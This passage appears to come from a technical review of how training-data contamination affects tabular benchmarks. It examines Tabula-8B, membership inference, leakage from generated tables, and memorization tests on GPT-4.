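None of those benchmarks was a table, but the test suits any table whose published rows are in random order, such as Adult. GPT-4 couldn't recite random rows of Adult, but the row-order test might detect a weaker memory of their order in a model that provides token probabilities. The test might also detect training on a copy with renamed columns, as long as the rows kept their order.

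But if the model learned the table from a copy in another order, it won't assign the published order a higher probability than a random one, and the test will miss the contamination. This would happen with Tabula-8B, which was trained on shuffled rows, even if T4 contained an exact copy of the file.

The opposite error occurs when the published order isn't random. In the women's labor table, the women who worked come first, and the benchmark's version numbers the rows. Any model that can continue a sequence will assign a higher probability to row 729 after row 728 than after row 12. Even a model that had never seen the table would then assign the published order a higher probability than nearly every shuffle. The price tables have the same problem because they are in date order and prices change gradually from day to day.

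Dropping the row numbers and shuffling only among women with the same label would help if the order within each group is arbitrary. Another safeguard is to run the test on a model that can't have seen the data. Oren and colleagues used a model trained only on biomedical papers, along with GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. They excluded the 14 of MMLU's 57 files that the test flagged for at least one of these models. They recommend that people shuffle datasets before publishing them and say that they did. Shuffling has no drawback for most tables, though it can't help if the model learned from a copy that someone else re-sorted.

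### Membership inference on tables

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behavior whether a particular item was in its training data. *Tab-MIA* (German, Antebi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this, built from five collections of tables. Three of them (WTQ, WikiSQL and TabFact) contain thousands of small Wikipedia tables. The other two are Adult and California Housing, which the researchers cut into chunks of 20 rows. They fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on half of each collection and then tried to distinguish that half from the other.

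These are the AUC ranges across the four models for Min-K%++, with the tables in a CSV-like format:

| Collection | One pass through the data | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.54–0.55 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.64–0.72 |
| California Housing | 0.54–0.59 | 0.63–0.73 | 0.74–0.88 |
| WTQ | 0.58–0.70 | 0.75–0.88 | 0.90–0.98 |
| WikiSQL | 0.62–0.68 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.83–0.89 |
| TabFact | 0.62–0.69 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.80–0.90 |

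After only three passes, AUCs approach 0.9 on the Wikipedia tables, the result German and colleagues emphasize, but training chunks from Adult are much harder to detect. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 5% of the unseen Adult chunks, Min-K%++ detected only 5% to 7% of the training chunks after one pass and 10% to 16% after three. Adult's rows share a small set of common values, which may be why they are hard to tell apart. Individual rows would probably be even harder to detect, since Shi and colleagues found that detection is more difficult for shorter texts.

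The benchmark's six formats are CSV-like lines, JSON, HTML, Markdown, "Age: 30" and "Age is 30." On WTQ, the CSV-like format gave the highest AUC for all four models, which fits the idea that repeated names and tags dilute the signal. German and colleagues explain the lower scores of HTML and JSON in a similar way, but this doesn't fit all their results. The formats "Age: 30" and "Age is 30." both repeat every column name, but on California Housing, Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.88 with the first and 0.56 with the second. Its highest score there, 0.89, was with HTML. The researchers report only one score per setting, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

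They also tested the effect of changing the format between training and testing, using Gemma-3 4B. The AUC averaged 0.85 when the two formats matched. When they differed, it averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.82. A model trained on CSV-like lines had an AUC of 0.87 on the same format, 0.82 on HTML and 0.64 on "Age is 30." sentences. A change of format therefore affects membership inference less than it affects n-gram matching. But moving from a CSV file to sentences, as benchmarks often do, removed most of the signal. The experiment kept the column names, values and row order the same, so it did not measure the effect of changing them.

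Finally, German and colleagues tested the four models without fine-tuning. They assumed that the models had trained on the WTQ tables, because these come from Wikipedia, and had GPT-4o mini write artificial tables for comparison. The AUCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.72, which they interpret as likely memorization. But unlike an invented table, a real table of election results or football scores agrees with what a model has learned about those events elsewhere, so general knowledge could produce the same gap, as it could in the multiple-choice questions about Adult.

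### Generated tables that repeat their source

Language models can generate artificial tables, which some companies and hospitals share in place of confidential ones. Ward, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tables Leak*, asked whether these tables reveal which real rows the model used. Using only the generated table and no token probabilities, they counted the single-character edits separating a real row from the most similar generated row, and treated a small count as a sign that the model had used the real row.

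One set of experiments used the real rows as examples in the prompt. Across 315 runs, the average AUC was 0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.58 for TabPFN-v2 and 0.54 for GPT-4o-mini. But in the 20 worst runs for each model, the AUC averaged 0.97 for both Llama and TabPFN-v2, and in some TabPFN-v2 runs the distances identified every row correctly.

Fine-tuned language models leaked less. RealTabFormer leaked the most of these, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.70 on five tables, even though its training includes a check against output that is too close to real rows. CT-GAN and TVAE, two older generators that don't produce text, had AUCs of about 0.5. Ward and colleagues attribute the leaks to generating numbers one token at a time. That can't be the whole explanation, because TabPFN-v2 takes tables as input directly instead of writing out rows as text.

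The usual privacy audits treat each row as a point in space and measure numerical distances, which can miss copied digits. If 1,234.56 becomes 9,234.56, the numbers are far apart but differ by only one character. In one TabPFN-v2 run, string distance separated used from unused rows perfectly, while the numerical measures failed to detect the leak. An audit of generated tables should therefore measure both string and numerical distances. It should also cover as much output as the owner plans to release, because larger releases from RealTabFormer revealed more.

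String comparison works here because the generated table has the same columns as the original, in the same order. It is still sensitive to formatting, and Ward and colleagues warn that writing 17.5 as 17.500 can hide a copied value. A good audit result is also weak evidence about whether a public benchmark was in the model's pretraining data, because the experiments concern rows supplied as examples or used for fine-tuning.

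### Confidence with and without other rows

Another approach measures how much a model benefits from seeing examples. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, call their version CoDeC. They compute the average log probability of a sample's tokens, then put another sample from the same dataset in front of it and compute the average again:

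Δ = average log p with the other sample − average log p without it

contamination score = number of samples with Δ below zero ÷ number of samples

If the dataset is new to the model, an added example usually helps by revealing the style and vocabulary. If the model has trained on the dataset, the example adds little and can disrupt what the model has memorized. The score is the percentage of samples whose probability falls when an example is added, so a dataset where this happens for 870 out of 1,000 samples scores 87%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination.

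On models with known training data, CoDeC separated whole training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for the loss and 78.5% for Min-K%. The training datasets were mostly large collections such as Wikipedia, while many of the unseen ones were benchmarks, so differences in the kind of text may have made the task easier. Fine-tuning a model on a dataset is a fairer check because the dataset stays the same, and doing so raised the CoDeC score above 90% for every dataset tested.

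The researchers list no tabular benchmarks among their datasets, and tables may be a difficult case. They found that a dataset of nearly identical samples scores close to zero even if the model has trained on it, because each sample reveals most of the next. Serialized rows are similar too, since they share all their column names and many values, so a contaminated table could look clean. Scoring only the tokens of the values would reduce the problem. There is some evidence that the method can work despite a shared template, because it detected fine-tuning on a mixture that included a Linux system log, whose lines follow fixed patterns.

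A high score would not prove that the model had trained on the test rows either. When a model was fine-tuned on some MMLU questions, the score was also high for MMLU questions it had not seen. Training on other rows from the same survey could likewise produce a high score for the test rows.

### Leaks planted on purpose

Researchers can measure how often a test is right only if they know what the model trained on. In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) therefore deliberately trained models on questions from MMLU and HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most plausible continuation of a text. For each of four models, they picked 600 questions that the model had answered wrongly and given low probabilities. They trained the model on 300 of these and tried to tell them apart from the other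 300.

They report F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct (precision) with the share of leaks that the test finds (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Flagging all 600 questions would give an F1 of 67%, since precision would be 50% and recall 100%. One test removed the first half of each question and checked whether the model still answered correctly. Its F1 was 51% to 71%, so it was hardly useful. Another test checked whether the model assigned the highest probability to the original order of the answer options, and its F1 was 78% to 96%. A third had the model write out the options and compared them with the originals, with an F1 of 82% to 100%.

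The option-order test could be adapted to tables by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to rows in the published column order and in other orders. But people often put related columns side by side, so a model might assign a higher probability to the published order without having seen the table.

Hidayat and colleagues trained on the leaked questions ten times, which makes detection easier than it would be after a single accidental copy. Shi and colleagues also planted test items and found that detection became harder as the training data grew and the items appeared less often. Both studies used text, as did the one by Oren and colleagues.

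German and colleagues did plant tables, but they fine-tuned their models only on those tables. A table in a pretraining corpus makes up a tiny share of the data, so even their results after one pass may be too optimistic for pretraining. Nobody appears to have planted a table in pretraining data with its columns renamed or reordered, like the copy of the women's labor table in T4.

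## Whether leaked tables raise benchmark scores

A table in the training data can raise a model's score only if the model trained on that table and learned something that helps on the test. The two main studies of Tabula-8B disagree about whether this happened. Gardner and colleagues compared benchmark tables that might be in T4 with ones that seemed absent from it, and found no clear evidence that contamination affected the results. Gorla and Puduppully compared Tabula-8B with models that had never trained on T4. They attribute most of its advantage to following instructions and knowing the answer format, and much of the rest to contaminated tables.

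### Flagged and clean tables

Gardner and colleagues divided their 329 benchmark tables into 102 that their column-name search had flagged and 227 that it had not. On each group, they compared Tabula-8B with XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. XGBoost learns only from the labeled examples it receives for each table, so contamination can't help it. Tabula-8B's lead over XGBoost was larger on the unflagged tables, the opposite of what would be expected if leaks had helped Tabula-8B.

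But the clean tables were easier than the flagged ones. Every model, including XGBoost, scored higher on them. The mix of benchmarks doesn't explain this, since UniPredict supplied about half of each group. Gardner and colleagues suspect that their search mostly flagged tables with generic column names, such as "v1" and "v2", and that models do worse on such tables.

Better column names would also help Tabula-8B but not XGBoost, which does not use them. In the experiment that replaced the column names in UniPredict, the original names added 3 to 5 points with 16 labeled examples. The clean tables may therefore have given Tabula-8B an advantage that hid a contamination effect of similar size.

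Matching errors also make the comparison less reliable. Many flagged tables were not real copies, and the search would have missed the T4 copy of the women's labor table because its columns were renamed. Gardner and colleagues also checked whether accuracy rose with the number of matching tables in T4 and found no clear relationship. This check has the same weakness, since tables with generic names get the most accidental matches.

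### How much of T4 the model read

Many leaked tables may have played no part in training, because Tabula-8B read only a fraction of T4. Each of its 40,000 training steps used 24 sequences of up to 8,192 tokens:

40,000 × 24 × 8,192 ≈ 7.9 billion tokens

This agrees with the total that Gardner and colleagues report and is 7.9% of T4's 100 billion tokens. The share of rows is only about 1.1%.

The two shares differ because the training sequences held about 328 tokens per row, while the totals for T4 imply only 48. That seems too low for rows written out with their column names and lists of possible labels, so the 100 billion may not count the full prompts. In that case, the true share is closer to 1%.

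If the model read a share *s* of T4, chosen at random, the chance that it read at least one of *m* copies of a row is:

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

| Copies in T4 | Chance if the model read 1.1% | Chance if it read 7.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 8% |
| 4 | 4% | 28% |
| 10 | 11% | 56% |
| 50 | 44% | 98% |

A Bitcoin row that occurs in four tables therefore had at most a 28% chance of appearing in training. A row of the women's labor table had a chance of between 1% and 8%, if T4 contains only the one copy that Gorla and Puduppully describe.

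Even then, the training program might have chosen a different column as the target. When a table had both categorical and numeric columns to choose from, the program chose a categorical one 90% of the time. If the T4 copy of the women's labor table has three yes/no columns and five numeric ones, the program would have chosen labor force participation about 30% of the time. The chance that the model was trained to predict this label for a given woman was therefore at most 2.4%. A price table usually has six numeric columns, so the closing price would be the target one time in six.

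These figures also mean that the comparison of flagged and clean tables could easily find no effect even if training on a leaked table helps a great deal. Suppose half of the 102 flagged tables have one real copy in T4, and the model was trained on 7.9% of those copies, or about four tables. Even if this raised its accuracy by 30 points on each of the four, the average for the flagged group would rise by only 1.2 points.

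### Controls that never trained on T4

Gorla and Puduppully avoided the problem of unequal tables by giving different models the same questions. Tabula-8B and the control, Alpaca, which was trained on general instructions, were both built on Llama 3 and started with whatever it had learned from benchmark tables, so comparing them can only show the effect of the later training. For each question, the models received the same four labeled examples and the same row, in different templates.

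On the 119 tables with binary or categorical targets, the averages were:

| Model | Accuracy | Lift (points) | Tables at or below the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 47.7% | −9.4 | 75.6% |
| Alpaca | 58.6% | +1.6 | 60.5% |
| Tabula-8B | 63.5% | +6.5 | 50.4% |

Always guessing the most common label would give an average accuracy of about 57%, which is 90% of Tabula-8B's. Gorla and Puduppully emphasize that Alpaca reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy without training on any tables, but its lift over this baseline was only a quarter of Tabula-8B's.

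They also calculate that instruction training accounts for 69% of the improvement from Llama 3-8B to Tabula-8B. That share is large partly because the base model did worse than guessing. It often seems to have failed to give a valid answer, as on the Peloton table. Learning to answer in the right format is a real improvement, but it doesn't show how well a model predicts.

Alpaca and Tabula-8B also differ in how, and how much, they were trained. Gorla and Puduppully trained Alpaca with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters, for one pass through 50,000 examples. Tabula-8B's developers updated all its parameters over 24 million rows. The gap between the models' scores therefore includes the effect of much more training, along with any benefit from learning to work with tables in general.

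### Removing the contaminated classification tables

When Gorla and Puduppully removed five contaminated tables (two Pokemon tables, Peloton, women's labor and Udemy), Tabula-8B's average lead over Alpaca fell only from 4.9 to 4.1 points. If contamination explained the lead, most of it should have disappeared.

Most of that small change comes from Peloton, where Tabula-8B beat Alpaca by 78 points. Alpaca+Q did nearly as well there without training on T4, so the leaked data accounts for less than the full change.

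The remaining 4.1 points could include undetected contamination, since the search covered only the ten highest-scoring tables in the benchmark. Tabula-8B also beat Alpaca by 44 points on a table of company employees, 35 on one of Indian cricket matches and 31 on one of German financial technology companies. These would be good tables to search for next. But Alpaca+Q scored 50.8% on the employee table, close to Tabula-8B's 53.7%, so a little training on other tables was enough to close most of that gap.

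Some of the most popular tables in the benchmark also show no benefit. Ten binary tables have a majority-class baseline of 65.1%, the same as the Pima Indians diabetes table, and appear to be copies of it. T4 probably contains many copies of such a popular table, so Tabula-8B is more likely to have trained on one of them than on the single known copy of the women's labor table. Yet Tabula-8B averaged 69.1% on the ten tables, while Alpaca+Q, a control that never trained on T4, averaged 72.2%.

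### Price tables and other numeric targets

The strongest result in favor of a contamination effect comes from numeric targets, where the model has to choose among four ranges. Alpaca had little idea how to answer in this form. Alpaca+Q had practiced it on 20 of the 46 tables, which left 26 for testing:

| Tables | Number | Tabula-8B's lift | Alpaca+Q's lift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and financial | 12 | 66.1 | 48.2 | 17.9 |
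| Other | 14 | 6.5 | 6.7 | −0.1 |
| All | 26 | 34.0 | 25.8 | 8.2 |

Gorla and Puduppully infer that Tabula-8B's advantage exists only where contamination is likely. The pattern fits that explanation, but price tables differ from the others in ways besides their presence in T4.

One difference is that the other prices in a row reveal the answer, as described earlier. In Gardner and colleagues' per-table results, XGBoost reached 90.3% on the Yahoo stock table after training on just 32 labeled days, and Tabula-8B scored 99.2% with no examples. The control's lower scores on such tables, between about 62% and 88%, suggest that it hadn't fully learned to compare a number with the ranges. Tabula-8B had far more data to learn this from. It trained on millions of rows, probably including many price tables, whereas Alpaca+Q trained on only two price series, for gold and for shares in the gaming company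 Roblox.

Rescaling the prices could separate practice from memory. If a researcher multiplied every price in a table and the limits of the four ranges by 1.37, the correct answers would stay the same, but the rows would no longer match anything in T4. A model that reads the answer from the other prices should do as well as before.

The result for the other 14 tables is also less informative than it looks. Neither model did much better than the baseline on them, so there was little skill to compare. On a table of Indian restaurants, both models scored below the baseline. The gap between the models also varied widely. Alpaca+Q led by 9.4 points on one table of US house prices, and Tabula-8B led by 13.5 on a table of horror films. With only 14 tables, an average difference of −0.1 is compatible with a true lead of several points for either model.

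### A leak in the control

The control, Alpaca+Q, may also have been trained on test data. Four of its 20 training tables are about insurance, and one of its 26 test tables is called "medical-insurance-price-prediction". Alpaca+Q scored 83.4% on that table, compared with 65.9% for Tabula-8B and 32.4% for the original Alpaca. Kaggle hosts many copies of a popular table of medical charges, so the test rows may well have been in Alpaca+Q's training data.

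Gorla and Puduppully say that holding out the 20 tables ensures that the control learned only the format. This is true only if none of those tables is a copy of a test table, and they don't describe checking for copies.

The insurance table isn't about stocks, but the published averages work out only if it is one of the 12 "stock and financial" tables. Ten of the 12 are price series, on which Tabula-8B's lift averages about 72 points. For the average across all 12 to be 66.1, the other two must average about 35 points, and no pair of the remaining tables comes close without the insurance table. The suspected leak therefore narrowed the 17.9-point gap. On the ten price series alone, Tabula-8B led by about 22 points.

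If the rows do overlap, the insurance table also shows, by accident and on a small scale, that leaks can raise scores. Unlike rows from most tables in T4, the leaked rows would have had the right target and the same question format as the test.

### Changing the data so that recall fails

An earlier experiment by Bordt and colleagues used a different approach. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tables that the models could partly recite and on newer ones that they couldn't. They presented each table in four formats:

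- Original: the values and column names appear as in the CSV file.
- Perturbed: some digits change slightly, and names and ID numbers are altered so that they no longer identify anyone.
- Task: column names and categories get new wording with the same meaning, so "BMI" becomes "Body mass index". Most numbers are rounded to two digits.
- Statistical: columns become X1, X2 and so on, categories become codes, and each numeric column is rescaled to have a mean of zero and a fixed variance.

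The prompts for the first two formats named the dataset, while the other two described only the task. A model that relies on recall should do worse as the rows become harder to recognize. One that understands the subject should do about equally well on the first three formats. These are GPT-4's accuracies:

| Table | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
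| Adult | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Diabetes | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Wine | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Iris | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| ACS Income (newer) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| ICU (newer) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| FICO (not freely available) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| ACS Travel (newer) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

GPT-4's accuracy fell by an average of 6 points from the original format to the task format on the five older tables, and rose by about 1 point on the four others. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 3 points on the older tables.

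Titanic accounts for half of GPT-4's total drop and is the clearest case of recall. Logistic regression reached only 79% on this table and boosted trees 80%, so the columns don't seem to contain enough information to reach GPT-4's 96%. GPT-4 could reproduce most rows of the file, and its accuracy fell to 82% once the passengers' names were altered. Tabula-8B scored 75% to 79% on the three full versions of Titanic in UniPredict, so if T4 contains Titanic, Tabula-8B doesn't seem to have memorized who survived.

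The other drops are smaller and harder to interpret. The score on Wine barely changed when the digits were altered, fell 8 points in the task format, and then rose slightly in the statistical format, even though that format is harder to recognize. The standard errors are 1 to 3 points, so some of this may be chance. Between the original and task formats, the score on Adult fell only 2 points, and the score on ACS Income, a newer census table designed to resemble Adult, fell 1. GPT-4 had memorized the opening rows of Adult but showed no sign of memorizing the rest. This suggests that whether a model has memorized a table's individual rows matters more than whether the table is on the web.

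Bordt and colleagues consider it very unlikely that other differences between the two groups of tables explain the pattern. They acknowledge, though, that they usually didn't know whether or how each table appeared in the models' training data. The training data for the GPT-4 version in this experiment ran to December 2023, so it could have included some of the newer tables, which date from 2022. That version passed none of the memorization tests on those tables.

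### Forecasts before and after the training cutoff

Bordt and colleagues also gave the models 20 consecutive daily values of a stock price, stock index or exchange rate and asked for the next one. They used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whose training data ended in 2021. The table shows GPT-4's average error as a percentage of the true value, with any single error capped at 2%:

| Series | GPT-4, 2020 | GPT-4, 2022 | Repeating the previous value, 2022 |
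|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar to yuan | 0.13% | 0.32% | 0.24% |
| Dollar to euro | 0.14% | 0.59% | 0.44% |
| NASDAQ | 0.07% | 1.30% | 1.20% |
| MSCI World | 0.30% | 1.03% | 0.92% |
| Netflix | 0.25% | 1.60% | 1.47% |

For 2022, GPT-4's forecasts were less accurate on every series than repeating the previous day's value. Its error for the NASDAQ was about 19 times smaller in 2020 than in 2022, even though the pandemic made stocks very volatile in 2020. Forecasting skill can't plausibly explain such a difference, so the model must have memorized many of the values.

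This task is much harder than the price questions in UniPredict, where the model sees other prices from the same day. The experiment shows that a model can memorize a price series well enough to distort a test, but it doesn't show that Tabula-8B did.

### Newer models on well-known tables

*Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (Ding, 2026) tested two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, on 18 public tables, using data from 126 students who ran the same tests independently. Each table had a fame score from 1 to 5, based on how often it appears in public tutorials and repositories. If contamination raised accuracy, the models should have made fewer errors on the more famous tables. The correlation between fame and error was −0.13, which is not significant. However, with 18 tables, only a correlation of about −0.47 or stronger would be significant, so the study could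 have missed a moderate effect.

Ding then altered six of the tables. Hiding the column names or the subject of the task had small and inconsistent effects. Replacing each number with its decile (0 for the lowest tenth of values, 9 for the highest) reduced the models' accuracy to near chance on the tables where they had done better than chance. A logistic regression trained on the same deciles lost little accuracy, so the deciles still contained most of the useful information.

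The drop was larger on the famous tables, possibly because the models had recognized their exact values. But the models had also done well on those tables to begin with, so they had more accuracy to lose. Ding therefore doesn't claim that the models had memorized the tables.

A drop in accuracy when the original numbers are removed is weak evidence of recall. Bordt and colleagues tested GPT-4 with a statistical format that also removes the natural scale of the numbers. It lost 20 points on ACS Income, a table it showed no sign of having memorized. A language model may have learned that a blood glucose of 180 is high, but that won't help it interpret a 9.

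### Planting tables at random

Ding concludes that only genuinely new data can isolate the effect of contamination, and Gorla and Puduppully suggest testing closed models on tables newer than the model. Nobody appears to have tested Tabula-8B this way. Even in such a test, the new tables could be easier or harder than the old ones.

Bordt and colleagues note that it would have been better to insert datasets into the training data at random. This is feasible for Tabula-8B because its code and data are public. A researcher could collect 100 new tables, add a random half of them to T4, train the model and test it on all 100. Random selection would make the two halves equally difficult on average. To show which kinds of leak matter, some of the added tables could have renamed columns, a different target or several near-copies.

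Gardner and colleagues' full training run took about six days on eight A100 GPUs, or roughly 1,150 GPU-hours. They ran several of their other experiments with a tenth of that compute, so a version of this test at that scale would take less than a day on the same machine.
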